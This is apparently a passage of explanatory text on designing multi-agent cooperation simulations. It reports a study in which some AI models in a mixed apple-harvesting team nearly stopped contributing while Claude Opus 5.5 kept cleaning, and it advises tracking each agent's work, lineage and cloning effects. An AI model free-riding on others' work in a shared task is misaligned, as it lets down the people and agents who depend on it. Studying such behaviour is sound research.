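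A productive group can still contain free-riders. Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped, and it earned far less than in a team of its own copies. Yet the mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one. Likewise, a large crop in the farming simulation doesn't show that free-riding has stopped. A designer should record each agent's watering, weeding and earnings separately, since an agent that never waters may be doing most of the weeding.

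To link these behaviours to copying, the simulation should record the parent's identity and a copy of the policy at each birth. Researchers can then count the descendants of farmers and free-riders and check whether a farmer's clones still farm later. *Phylotrack* (2024) provides software for recording such family trees. If copying favours neither group and the population size is fixed, the chance that every agent eventually descends from an original farmer equals the farmers' starting share. If 24 of 32 agents start as farmers, their descendants would then take over in 75% of runs on average, so a takeover in eight runs out of ten is not good evidence that copying favours farming.

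Runs should also continue long after the population reaches its cap, because a slow decline can look like stable cooperation at first. When the population reaches the cap, a designer can save it and continue it twice, once with cloning and once without. If farming declines only without cloning, continued copying was maintaining it. If farming lasts in both versions, cloning may have helped to build the farming population without being needed to preserve it.
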